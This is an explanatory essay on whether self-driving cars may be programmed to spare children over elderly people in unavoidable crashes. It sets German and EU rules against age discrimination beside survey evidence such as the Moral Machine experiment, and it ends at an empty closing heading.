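# Whether self-driving cars may spare the young despite rules against age discrimination

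## What is the conflict between treating everyone equally and sparing the young?

A self-driving car is a vehicle whose software does all the driving, at least within set conditions, with no human ready to step in. Such a car will sometimes be unable to avoid hitting someone, and its designers must decide in advance what it will do. Ethics codes, most notably the one a German government commission issued in 2017, forbid designers to have the car choose between people by age. But in surveys, many people say they would have the car hit an old person rather than a child.

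The philosopher Patrick Lin put the disagreement into one case. A car is about to crash and can turn only two ways: to the left it will hit a girl of eight, to the right a grandmother of 80. At the car's speed either of them would die, and if the car goes straight on it kills both. That last detail closes off an easy answer, which would be to have the car hold its course and call that neutral. (For anyone still inclined to go straight on, Lin puts ten or a hundred other pedestrians in the way.)

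The case for sparing the girl is that nearly all of her life is still to come, while the grandmother has had her share of love, work and family. The girl is also more innocent than almost any adult, and the grandmother might well offer to die in her place if there were time to ask. But the grandmother's right to life is no weaker than the girl's, and a reason for treating two people differently isn't necessarily legitimate, since people can also find reasons to prefer one sex or race. Lin finds that, under engineers' professional codes, it is wrong to choose either victim because of her age. He isn't comfortable with a random choice either, since it leaves a life to chance when there may be real, if distasteful, reasons to prefer one outcome. In Stanford CIS's *Should a driverless car kill the kid or the retiree?*, an excerpt that Stanford's Center for Internet and Society took from Politico,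 Lin doubts that such dilemmas have a resolution everybody would accept.

In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a 2017 interview from the Technical University of Munich, the interviewer put much the same choice to Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist at the university and one of the German commission's fourteen members. Lütge said cars should not decide by a person's characteristics, "whether age, physical condition or sex". Human dignity is inviolable, he said, so nobody may program a car to hit the man with the walking frame when in doubt. The interviewer objected that most drivers would probably do just that. Lütge did not dispute this, but answered that a driver is a human being with a moral framework and the capacity to choose, whereas the commission had to consider how people may program a system for future situations.

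His position doesn't systematically favour the old. He describes a case in which a car is on a narrow road between a cliff face and a drop, and a child appears too close for it to stop. He thinks programmers must not decide to sacrifice the driver, so the car should brake as hard as it can and stay on the road, even though it may hit the child.

### Where the cars are

Cars that fit the definition already carry the public. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, offered fully autonomous rides in 14 cities in September 2026, according to its *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). It added Las Vegas on 15 September, according to *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026). Tesla runs cars without a supervisor on board in parts of Texas and Florida. In China, the most prominent service is Apollo Go, run by the technology company Baidu. According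 to China Daily, it gave 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025 and had a presence in 22 cities worldwide that October.

Europe is behind in deploying self-driving cars. Uber and the British company Wayve opened London's first robotaxi service in September 2026, but its cars still had a driver ready to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026), so they fall outside the definition. Waymo planned to begin in Germany, where the strict rule on age comes from, by mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

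### Deciding before the crash

For Lin's case, a collision is unavoidable when every manoeuvre open to the car will probably hurt someone. This is narrower than being unable to stop in time. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. If a pedestrian steps out eight metres ahead, the car is still doing about 29 km/h when it reaches that spot. But if the lane alongside is empty, the car can steer around the pedestrian. A choice between victims arises only if every alternative path also has a person in it or leads to serious harm for the people in the car.

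Situations in which a car can avoid only one of two people are rare, and safer driving makes them rarer. Waymo reports that its cars had 93% fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers over 270 million autonomous miles through June 2026. That figure covers crashes of every kind, so it doesn't show how often a car faced such a choice.

Designers also cannot leave the choice to a human in the moment. Lin cites simulator experiments in which drivers who had been reading or napping needed up to 40 seconds to regain awareness of the traffic, but a typical accident leaves only one or two seconds to react. Remote staff are no quicker. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin (2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco during which Waymo cars stopped at dark junctions and sent a remote team requests for confirmation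 faster than the team could handle them. A car can wait for an answer at a junction, but one that is already too close to stop in time has to act on its programming.

When a driver swerves and kills someone, the public attributes the death to instinct and panic. Stanford CIS's *What Autonomous Cars Can Teach Us About Driving* makes this point about one of Lin's crash scenarios. A programmer can't blame panic, because the programmer decides perhaps a year before the crash, with time to think and colleagues to consult. In remarks to Politico, which Stanford CIS reproduces, Lin concludes that premeditation "is the difference between manslaughter and murder".

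That goes too far as a legal claim. A murderer typically means a particular person to die, whereas a programmer who writes an instruction for emergencies hopes that no car will ever carry it out and doesn't know whom it would affect. Lütge relies on this lack of knowledge to defend software that reduces the number of casualties. His interviewer had reminded him that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court forbade the state to shoot down a hijacked airliner, even to save more people on the ground. Lütge replied that the passengers are real people whom the state can identify, whereas a programmer reduces casualties "without knowing who the victims are or classifying them beforehand".

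The first half of that reply would also excuse an instruction to spare the young, since whoever writes it doesn't know the victims either. The distinction therefore depends on the second half. Software can count people without sorting them into kinds, but it has to sort them by age to spare the young. That difference leaves open whether sorting by age is wrong in itself, and Lütge assumes that it is.

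A substantial part of Lin's point survives. The designer has had time to consider the matter and can fairly be expected to justify the result to an 80-year-old who asks. The instruction also applies to every car the manufacturer sells, which makes it a policy towards the old rather than one driver's single decision to swerve towards an old man.

Some of the unease about programmed choices may be prejudice against machines. Slotkin argues that people demand flawless performance from machines but tolerate crashes by human drivers that kill about 115 Americans on an average day. The objection that these choices are made in advance doesn't depend on that double standard, because it would also apply to a driving instructor who taught pupils to aim for pensioners.

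### A relative of the trolley problem

Lin's case is a version of the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments that began with a 1967 paper by the British philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it to another track, where it will kill one. Most people approve of diverting the tram but disapprove of pushing a man off a bridge to stop it, although either act kills one person to save five. Philosophers have long argued about what explains the difference.

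When a car must hit either a child or an old person, there is one victim either way, so comparing the number of victims doesn't help decide between them. Age is then the obvious basis for choosing.

Many engineers dislike this kind of example and would rather have the car keep to a safe speed and distance so that the choice never arises. *The folly of trolleys*, from the US research institute Brookings, argues that experts who fix on the trolley problem overlook other design choices that are far more important morally and that can be recognised only with some grasp of the mathematics behind the cars' learning. This is plausible as a claim about where an ethics team should spend its time, but the question about age remains, because the codes already answer it and people disagree with that answer. Lin defends odd cases by comparing them to laboratory conditions. Scientists have sent spiders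 into orbit to learn how weightlessness affects their webs, and the experiment is useful even though no spiders live there.

### Four things to do with the intuition

An ethical principle is a general statement of what is right or forbidden. One example is the German commission's Rule 9, which forbids distinguishing between people by personal features such as age in an unavoidable accident. A moral intuition is a judgment about a particular case that seems right without being derived from a principle, such as the judgment that a car should not hit the little girl in its path.

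Intuitions vary in quality. Someone who picks the grandmother after three seconds on a survey website has reported a snap reaction. If the same person learns what a car can and can't detect, thinks it over for a week, sets aside any worry about their own children or parents, and still picks the grandmother, they hold a considered judgment, which is a moral judgment made with knowledge of the facts, time to think and no personal stake. Unlike a snap reaction, a considered judgment might be a good reason to depart from a published rule.

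Designers who are inclined to spare the girl but face a principle of equal treatment could respond in four ways.

The designers could reject the intuition that the car should spare the young. The car would then ignore age, as Lütge wants, and the designers would explain the intuition as sentiment or a habit of valuing old people less.

They could keep the principle as the correct general rule but make an exception and have the car spare the girl. This would be an override, which means acting against a principle in a case it clearly covers. Overrides are common in ordinary life. For example, a woman who has promised to meet a friend overrides her promise if she drives an injured stranger to hospital instead. The promise was still binding, which is why she owes the friend an explanation.

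People who want to spare the young could rewrite the principle of equal treatment to ban distinctions by every personal feature except age. They would then have to explain why they exempt age but not physical condition, since illness, like old age, can leave a person with fewer years to live. They would also have to accept what the new wording implies in cases they hadn't considered, such as a choice between a 30-year-old and a 50-year-old.

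Or they could conclude that the principle never covered the case. Lin mentions a film director who turns down adult actors for the part of a child. Nobody thinks the director has broken a ban on age discrimination, because age is relevant to the part. If the years a person has left were relevant to a crash in the same way, a general ban on age discrimination wouldn't apply to it. Lin doubts they are. Rule 9 leaves almost no room for this argument, since it mentions both age and unavoidable accidents.

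Making an exception to the principle, rewriting it and concluding that it never applied could all lead to the same software, but they differ in who is entitled to do them. An engineer can interpret an ethics code in good faith, but has no authority to rewrite one that a national commission issued. An engineer who overrides the code is knowingly putting a non-compliant car on the road.

The woman with the injured stranger breaks her promise once, because of the facts in front of her, but an exception in a car's program applies whenever its conditions are met, in every car that runs the program. The exception is therefore already a rule, and it conflicts with the rule it departs from. This makes it much harder for a designer than for a driver to tell overriding a principle from rewriting it.

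### Correct, imposable, workable

People who argue about the girl and the grandmother are often arguing about different questions. One is whether the intuition that the girl has the stronger claim is correct. Another is whether the public may impose that intuition, by law or through its demands on manufacturers, on people who disagree and may themselves die because of it. A third is whether a car can act on it, given what its sensors detect in the second before an impact.

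Any combination of answers is possible. The girl might have the stronger claim even if a state that owes its citizens equal treatment may not enforce that claim against the old. The public might be entitled to decide and still decide wrongly. And a sound judgment with full public backing would do little good if the car mistook a short adult for a child.

Lütge's exchange with his interviewer mixes these questions. The remark that most drivers would spare the child is a claim about how people behave. By itself, it doesn't show that they are right or that designers may build their preference into everyone's car. Lütge replies that a programmed system is not a human being making a choice. That reply concerns what designers may do, and it leaves open whether a driver who spares the child has chosen well.

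## What do ethics codes and laws say about age, and why?

Lütge's refusal to let a car choose by age follows a rule he helped write. In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) to draw up guidelines for self-driving cars. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it, and its members included philosophers, criminal lawyers, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and a Catholic auxiliary bishop. The twenty rules it published in June 2017 were advice to the minister and had no legal force of their own.

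Rule 9 covers unavoidable accidents. It bans offsetting victims against one another and distinguishing between them by personal features such as age. It allows programming that reduces the number of injuries, and it protects people who had no part in creating the risk. Parts of the rule nearly contradict each other, but the ban on using age is clear.

### Rule 9 clause by clause

Under Rule 9, any distinction by personal features (age, gender, and physical or mental constitution) is "strictly prohibited" in an unavoidable accident. So designers may not have the car turn towards Lin's grandmother because she is old, or towards the girl out of respect for the elderly. But Rule 9 doesn't specify what the car should do instead. A car programmed to choose at random or always turn to the same side would comply. According to Rule 8, nobody can program a decision between one life and another so that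 it is "ethically unquestionable". This is compatible with a strict ban, since the commission can exclude a bad reason for choosing without having found a good one.

An 80-year-old is more likely than a child to die from the same impact, so a car that tried to minimise expected deaths would, other things being equal, steer away from the older person. On a strict reading, Rule 9 forbids this too, because it covers physical constitution, which includes frailty.

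The ban on offsetting victims means, at its plainest, that a car may not kill one person to save several. If the girl had her brother with her, designers could not treat his presence as a reason to hit the grandmother. Even with one person on each side, people who would spare the girl often reason that she stands to lose about seventy years and the grandmother perhaps ten. This is also a way of offsetting victims, counting years instead of lives, and it would be strange to forbid weighing five lives against one but allow weighing seventy years against ten.

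The commission also holds that nobody may require a person to sacrifice herself for others, even if there is no other way to save them. Lin suggests that the grandmother might offer to die in the girl's place. She is free to offer, but a programmer can't make that choice for her in advance.

The next sentence of Rule 9 appears to qualify this by saying that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving defends such programming, as Lütge did, on the grounds that the programmer doesn't know who the victims will be. It adds that a program that lowers every road user's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it will eventually kill. It compares this to compulsory vaccination, which reduces the risk for all but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

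A small calculation shows why this argument works for numbers and fails for age. Suppose a car must hit either one pedestrian or a pair. If it chooses at random, each of the three has a one in two chance of being hit. If it always spares the pair, and each person is equally likely to be the lone pedestrian, everyone's chance falls to one in three, so all three have reason to agree to that program beforehand.

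If the car must hit either a child or an old person, a random choice again gives each a one in two chance of being hit. A program that spares the young reduces the child's chance to zero and raises the old person's to certainty. The number of deaths stays the same, and the old person knows beforehand that the program puts her at a disadvantage. The comparison changes over whole lives, since every old person was once young. Even for a program that minimizes the number of deaths, the commission's condition holds only roughly, because a person who usually walks alone gains less from it than one who usually walks in company.

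The commission refuses to conclude from this argument that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and it classifies any killing by a self-driving car as a wrong. But it concedes that if several lives are already in imminent danger, it would seem reasonable to choose the course that kills the fewest people. The members could not reach a consensus on this point and recommended more study. Lin's case falls within this disputed area, because the car will kill both pedestrians if it goes straight on. The concession would favour turning, but it doesn't help decide whether to turn left or right.

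Rule 9 ends by forbidding people who take part in creating traffic risks to sacrifice people who don't. If an 80-year-old is riding in the car and a child is on the pavement, the car may not save its passenger by mounting the pavement and hitting the child. The same holds if they swap places. The clause doesn't apply to a choice between two pedestrians on the pavement. It is also unclear who counts as involved, since a cyclist creates some risk and a child who runs into the road after a ball arguably does too.

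Discussing a case much like Lütge's narrow road above a drop, the commission denies that using a car can commit anyone to giving up their life for bystanders in an emergency. It also worries that a state would be acting paternalistically if it prescribed the "correct" answer in advance.

### Dignity and the hijacked airliner

The commission's main reason for these prohibitions is human dignity, which Article 1(1) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, declares inviolable. The commission looked to the airliner judgment that Lütge's interviewer had raised for what dignity excludes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament authorised the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that somebody was about to use to kill people. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) held that this violated the right to life, in conjunction with the guarantee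 of dignity, insofar as it affected innocent people on board. The state would have been treating the passengers as mere instruments for saving others. The court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), gives as a second ground that the federation had no power to pass such a law.

The airliner case was about numbers of people rather than age, but part of the court's reasoning applies to age too. One argument for the law was that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. The Federal Constitutional Court answered that life and dignity have the same protection however long a person's existence will last. If having only minutes left doesn't weaken a passenger's claim against the state, then the grandmother's claim can't be weaker because she has only ten years left.

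This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to count the years people have left. It is a weaker reply to the view that the grandmother has already had her fair share of life, which is about the years she has lived and raises a separate question about justice.

In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair (2023) argues that the commission should not have relied on the judgment about hijacked airliners. Shooting down a plane means deliberately and almost certainly killing particular people, whereas a car's software compares probabilities of collision and injury, usually without knowing whether anyone will die. Road users also share a danger that they take on every day, unlike the passengers in a hijacked plane and the spectators in the stadium it is heading for. Kirchmair finds the commission's explanation of Rule 9 inconsistent because the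 commission first relies on the judgment, then distinguishes cars from it, and then refuses to accept what follows from that distinction.

These are good objections to the ban on offsetting, and the commission was familiar with them. Eric Hilgendorf, the criminal lawyer who chaired its working group on unavoidable harm, has suggested that the doctrine that one life weighs as much as any number of lives may survive only as long as such decisions remain hypothetical cases in textbooks. But the objections do little to weaken the ban on considering age. The appeal to a shared danger depends on people not knowing which group they will be in, and people know roughly how old they are. Kirchmair himself wants the law to permit or even require protecting the larger group, but he does not ask it to relax the ban on considering personal characteristics.

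German criminal law took the same position long before self-driving cars existed. The criminal lawyer Frank Schuster explains in *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice* (2023) that an emergency justifies a harmful act only if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the interest it harms. One life can't outweigh another, because each has the highest possible value, so sacrificing a "withered old man" for a strong young one is unlawful. The law may excuse someone who kills to save himself or a person close to him, but the act is still unlawful. A father who steers into a pensioner to save his daughter could rely on that excuse, but a driver who did it to save a stranger's child could not.

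The interviewer remarked to Lütge that most drivers would hit the man with the walking frame. Doing so deliberately would be illegal, but prosecutors would rarely charge a driver, because drivers in real emergencies react by reflex. A programmer has no such defence, and many German authors hold that someone who programs a car to steer into a bystander could face a manslaughter charge even if the manoeuvre saved many people.

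Schuster rejects that view. He argues that when the car is being programmed, nobody is yet in a safe position that the program would take away, so the law has no compelling reason to favour one potential victim over another. He would let cars protect the greater number, but not choose by age or gender. He is thus another critic who would relax Rule 9 on numbers but keep its ban on distinguishing by personal features.

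### Age is missing from the constitution's list

Under Article 3(3) of the Basic Law, the state may not favour or disfavour anyone because of sex, parentage, race, language, homeland and origin, faith, or religious or political opinions, and it may not disfavour anyone because of disability. Of the features in Rule 9, gender therefore has explicit constitutional backing, and physical or mental constitution has a good deal. The list does not include age, and an explicit ban on age discrimination would have given Rule 9 a simpler foundation.

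The omission is understandable, since the law often distinguishes by age, as in voting, pensions and criminal responsibility. Schuster notes that German civil law also does so in traffic, where it does not hold children under ten responsible for accidents.

The constitution may still forbid a car to spare the young. Article 3(1), which makes everyone equal before the law, requires a reason for unequal treatment, and a weighty one when lives are at stake. But a good enough reason satisfies that requirement, and supporters of sparing children will think they have one. The strictness of Rule 9 on age therefore has to come from dignity and the right to life.

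The rule's authority depends partly on whether dignity forbids ranking lives by age. If it does, parliament can't lift the ban even by amending the constitution, because Article 79(3) puts the principles of Article 1 beyond amendment. If it doesn't, the ban is a policy choice, possibly a wise one, and the constitution lets parliament choose differently for good reasons. The airliner judgment makes the first reading more plausible but doesn't settle the matter, because the court wasn't asked about age.

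In November 2022, German legislators also barred hospitals from selecting patients by age if a pandemic left them short of intensive-care places, but allowed selection by short-term chance of survival. The Constitutional Court voided these rules in 2025 because the federation lacked the power to enact them. Schuster points out that doctors overwhelmingly regard old age as lowering a patient's short-term chance of survival. Age can therefore still influence who is selected. Designers of self-driving cars face the same difficulty if they want to minimise deaths and ignore age, except that frailty would be a reason to protect old people rather than to pass them over.

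### How the rule became law

In 2021 the Act on Autonomous Driving made part of Rule 9 law by adding section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. The current text, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909, last amended in May 2026), requires driverless cars to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage. If the system can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must take their importance into account and put human life first. If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it may not weigh them further by personal characteristics.

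That provision does not contain the word "age", but the government's explanatory memorandum to the bill, printed as the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 19/27439*, does. Citing the Ethics Commission, the memorandum gives age, gender, and physical or mental constitution as examples of personal characteristics. A memorandum is not law, but German courts use such documents to interpret statutes, so there is little doubt that section 1e covers age. The memorandum derives the constitutional limits primarily from dignity and the right to life, as one would expect, since Article 3(3) does not list age. It also explains that the statute doesn't resolve particular dilemmas because any list of cases would be incomplete, so the government preferred a general framework for programmers.

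The statutory ban is wider than Rule 9 because it applies when lives are in danger, even if the car is not certain to hit anyone. But it covers only danger to life, which makes it narrower in that respect. If a slow-moving car could at worst break someone's leg, section 1e, read literally, would not stop the designers from preferring that the car injure an old person rather than a young one, whereas Rule 9 would.

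The ban applies to manufacturers, through the operating permit, and not to human drivers. Under the Bundesministerium der Justiz's text, the manufacturer must give the Federal Motor Transport Authority a binding declaration that the car meets all the technical requirements of section 1e, and must repeat the declaration in the operating manual. The authority grants the permit on that basis. If it later withdraws the permit, the manufacturer can object, but the withdrawal stays in effect while the objection is pending. A company that secretly programmed its cars to spare the young would therefore be making a false declaration about every car of that type.

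Parliament left out the more contested parts of Rule 9. As Kirchmair observes, the Act has no general ban on offsetting victims, and no duty to protect the larger group either. A 2022 decree filled one gap, after a Mercedes representative said the company's cars would put their occupants first. It forbids cars to rank the protection of other road users and bystanders below that of their occupants. This is weaker than the commission's protection of bystanders, because it stops manufacturers from preferring the occupants without requiring them to prefer anyone else. Manufacturers otherwise keep a lot of freedom. Kirchmair objects that the Act's general instruction to reduce harm allows many different programs, and that a car needs more precise instructions than a human driver does.

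Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, point out another gap in the Act, which doesn't define "personal characteristics". They ask about a car that must hit either a jaywalker or a person obeying the law, and they doubt that obeying traffic rules is a characteristic of the same kind as ethnicity or age. Their doubt is reasonable, because crossing on red is something a person does on one occasion, while the examples in the memorandum are all more lasting features. Schuster would count a pedestrian's fault against them, since it seems unfair to make an innocent person suffer for somebody else's recklessness.

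He makes an exception for children, who are especially at risk in traffic and whom the law doesn't hold responsible. The exception is humane, but it makes age a factor again. The car would have to recognise that the person running into its path is a child and weigh the situation differently for that reason, which looks very much like the weighting that section 1e forbids. Counting fault against everyone alike would be harsh on children, who are prone to run into the road. Ignoring fault altogether avoids both problems, but it would sometimes let a careful pedestrian die to save a careless one.

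Kriebitz and colleagues want legislators and courts to settle such questions rather than manufacturers, because companies lack the moral legitimacy to interpret fundamental norms where ethics gives no clear answer. But the statute doesn't address them, and every car on the road has software that will do something when a jaywalker and a law-abiding pedestrian are both in its path. Until the law is clearer, the manufacturer's engineers determine what the car does.

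### Rules outside Germany

The European Union has adopted nearly the same ban in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the technical conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. As Kirchmair quotes it, where a risk to human life is unavoidable, the driving system shall not provide for "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". The regulation applies directly in every member state, so a manufacturer with EU approval would still have to comply with it if the German parliament repealed its own ban.

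Under a neighbouring clause, a car's strategy for avoiding or softening collisions should take account of how vulnerable the road users are. The two clauses are easy to reconcile if vulnerability means being on foot or on a bicycle, but if it includes the frailty of an 80-year-old or the small body of a child, one clause recommends what the other forbids.

In 2020 an expert group appointed by the European Commission was more cautious. It declined to give a solution for every dilemma and wanted to involve the public in finding solutions. Under its central test, which Anna Romanova (2024) quotes in *Elements of Legislation for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a car's behaviour in a critical situation counts as ethical if it emerges from a continuous distribution of risk that aims at safer roads and at "equality between categories of road users". These categories seem to be groups such as pedestrians,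 cyclists and drivers, so a program that favoured young cyclists over old ones could still meet the equality requirement if it treated cyclists and drivers equally. The group also opposed discrimination in how self-driving cars serve people, but its report was advisory.

Engineers also have professional codes. Lin relies on the code of the IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers, which lists age among the grounds on which members may not discriminate. The code binds members personally, wherever they work, though the association can do little more than expel those who break it. The IEEE did not write the clause with crash software in mind, so Lin has to extend it from how engineers treat people to how their products treat people.

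| Text | Does it list age? | Whom does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 9 (Germany, 2017) | Yes | Nobody; advice to the transport minister |
| Section 1e, Road Traffic Act (Germany, 2021) | Only in the explanatory memorandum | Manufacturers, through the operating permit |
| Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 (EU) | No, only "personal characteristics" | Manufacturers seeking EU approval |
| Expert group's test for dilemmas (EU, 2020) | No, only "categories of road users" | Nobody; advice to the European Commission |
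| IEEE code of ethics | Yes | Members of the association |

Romanova thinks that lists of this kind are misconceived, because criteria such as age and sex are meaningful to humans but not to a mathematical algorithm. But the prohibitions apply to the people who build and sell the car. An engineer can train software to estimate age from a camera image and assign a number to the result, which can leave an older person worse off even if the software doesn't understand what old age is.

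Waymo runs its driverless service in the United States, where Kirchmair found in 2023 that no federal or state law regulated moral dilemmas of this kind. Arizona, for example, requires a car to reach a condition that reduces the risk of a crash if its driving system fails, but has no provision for a crash that the car can't avoid. Germany's ban on weighting by age will apply to Waymo if it seeks permission to carry passengers there without a driver.

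## Do people want cars to spare the young?

Lütge's interviewer assumed that most drivers would spare a child rather than an old man. If that is right, Rule 9 and the laws based on it forbid a car to do what most people would do at the wheel. Researchers have tested this assumption with an online game, questionnaires and driving simulators. Participants preferred to spare the young in nearly all of these studies, but how strongly they did so depended heavily on which other answers the researchers offered.

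### The Moral Machine

The largest of these experiments is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories.

Each visitor saw drawings of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and the visitor chose what it should do. Each session had 13 dilemmas: two each for age, gender, fitness, social status, number of victims and species (people against pets), and one generated at random. The software also varied which group was in the car's path, whether the victims were pedestrians or passengers, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

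In the age dilemmas, the two groups were the same size, from one to five people, and the software matched them by sex. A girl in one group might be paired with a woman or an old woman in the other. "Young" in the results therefore means "younger", because some of the choices were between an adult and an old person, with no child involved.

To measure how much age counted, Awad and colleagues calculated its average marginal component effect. They worked out how often visitors spared the younger groups in the age dilemmas and subtracted the corresponding figure for the older groups. Because the software varied the other features independently of age, their influence averages out, and the team reweighted the data where some versions had come up more often than others. The result was:

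P(spared | younger) − P(spared | older) = 0.49

Exactly one group survives each dilemma, so the two probabilities must add up to 1. They are therefore about 0.745 and 0.255, meaning visitors spared the younger group roughly three times out of four. The effect was slightly larger for sparing more lives rather than fewer, and larger again for sparing people rather than pets. Whether the car swerved or stayed on course had little effect (0.06).

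The effects of age and number are close partly because of which dilemmas the team included. In the published analysis, an age dilemma always set younger people against older ones. Awad and colleagues point out that if they had added dilemmas in which both groups were of the same kind, with equal weight, the effect of age would have halved and the effect of number would have stayed the same. When children face children, a young group survives half the time whatever the visitor chooses. Averaging that half with the 0.745 from dilemmas between young and old gives about 0.62, and the same calculation for the old gives about 0.38. The difference falls to roughly 0.25 without any change in visitors' preferences, so the three-in-four figure is a safer guide to what they wanted.

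In the ranking of individual characters, babies, girls, boys and pregnant women came top. Old men and old women ranked below homeless people and above only dogs, criminals and cats.

Awad and colleagues say the preference for the young "clearly clashes" with Rule 9. They don't conclude that governments should follow this preference, but they warn that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and will inevitably face a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children. The backlash is their prediction, not something the website measured.

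### Who played, and where

The visitors were not a representative sample. About 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The team reweighted its American answers to match census figures for age, sex, income and education, and the strongest preferences barely changed. This correction is reliable only if, for example, 70-year-olds who play an online game about fatal crashes think like 70-year-olds who don't, which may well be false.

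Nearly half a million visitors also filled in a survey about themselves. The team split them by age, sex, income, education, politics and religion, and found no subgroup that preferred to spare the old. Even the oldest quarter of respondents favoured the young. But the sample was young overall, so that quarter may not have included many people as old as the grandmother.

Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least a hundred respondents into three clusters by the pattern of their answers. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Southern cluster, made up of Latin America, France and some territories with French ties, had the strongest preference for the young. The preference was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The team links this to the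 emphasis on respect for older people in collectivist cultures, and it found a weaker preference for the young in countries that score as more collectivist. The correlation can't show that respect for elders is the cause, but it counts against treating the three-in-four figure as true of people in general.

A more basic worry is that the same visitors also preferred, less strongly, to spare women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people. Few people would defend a car programmed to hit a homeless person to spare an executive. Anyone who cites the Moral Machine against Rule 9 has to explain why the visitors' preference about age should carry more weight than their preference about status.

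### Letting people ask for equal treatment

The Moral Machine makes respondents choose one victim or the other and doesn't let them ask for equal treatment. Bigman and Gray (2020) argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this design makes people appear prejudiced. If a website made people choose between killing a black pedestrian and a white one, the totals might well show a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean anyone wanted cars to take race into account.

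For the main one of their three studies, the two psychologists recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, with samples designed to match each population by age, gender and ethnicity. They excluded 647 who failed at least one attention check, which left 2,352. The American sample was short of people over 58, a modest flaw in a study that asks about elderly people. The psychologists asked about each feature separately, as a matter of policy, instead of showing drawings of crashes. For age, they asked whether self-driving cars should kill children and save elderly people, or kill elderly people and save children. Half the participants, chosen at random, had only those two answers, while the other half could also say that cars should treat the lives of children and elderly people equally.

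When people had only two answers, the results closely matched the Moral Machine's, but when they could also choose equal treatment, most did. On gender, 87.7% of the group with two answers saved women, while 97.9% of the group with three wanted equal treatment. The majority for treating young and old equally was smaller, at 77.3%, according to *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025). Bigman is an author of both papers, which makes the figure more credible.

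People may have liked the third answer because it was the only one that didn't mention killing, so Bigman and Gray ran a second study with 843 Americans from an online panel. This time the neutral answer said that cars should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for neutrality stayed very high for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). On age it fell substantially, by 16 percentage points to 61.1%, so nearly four people in ten wanted the car to take account of age even though they could ask it not to. Bigman and Gray nevertheless describe lawfulness as the only substantial departure from the first study, since 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

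In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One decided only by features of the situation, such as how many people it would kill and whether it had to swerve. The other also used personal features such as age, gender and status. Most participants (89.9%) chose the first car. This is good evidence that people oppose a car that uses all these personal features, but weak evidence about age alone, because a participant who wanted to spare children but objected to favoring the rich had to accept or reject both.

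### The reply and the sliders

In its *Nature* reply to Bigman and Gray's comment, the Moral Machine team concedes that visitors had no way to say outright that age should not count. But every dilemma involved other features, so visitors who thought cars should ignore age could have decided by, say, who was crossing legally. If everyone had done so, the measured effect of age would have been near zero.

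That is correct, but the Moral Machine's result is also compatible with a nearly even split between people who want age to count and people who don't. Suppose some visitors always spared the younger group and the rest ignored age, sparing each group half the time. An effect of 0.49 would then mean that 49% of the choices came from visitors who always spared the young and 51% from visitors who ignored age.

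The team also objects to the wording. "Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" sounds kind and doesn't mention that somebody dies. Fewer people would pick the same policy if it were described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. The team notes that the more neutral wording in the second study had already lowered support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

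The team also had unpublished data. After their 13 decisions, visitors could go to a page with nine sliders, one for each feature. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and setting it to the middle meant that age should make no difference. More than 99% of the visitors who saw the page moved at least one slider, which gave the team answers from 585,531 people. Equality was the most common setting for gender, fitness and the choice between passengers and pedestrians, but not for age, where the settings leaned clearly towards the young. The pattern held when the team counted only people who had moved the slider in question.

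The sliders have a weakness. Each started at an estimate of the visitor's preference, which the software derived from the 13 choices the visitor had just made. People tend to leave things roughly where they find them and to stay consistent with what they just did. But the slider for social status started in the same way, and visitors moved it to equality even though they had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas. If the starting position had dictated the answers, they should have left that slider where it was too.

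Bigman and Gray were right that a forced choice can't show whether people want to rank others or are only breaking a tie, and the preference for executives seems to be largely a product of that design. The age preference is more robust. It weakened a good deal when people could ask for equal treatment in words, but it remained when they used sliders, and a large minority still expressed it in the second questionnaire. The Moral Machine team may also be right that many people have unsettled, inconsistent views, and that each method measures a different part of them.

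### Outrage at deliberate targeting

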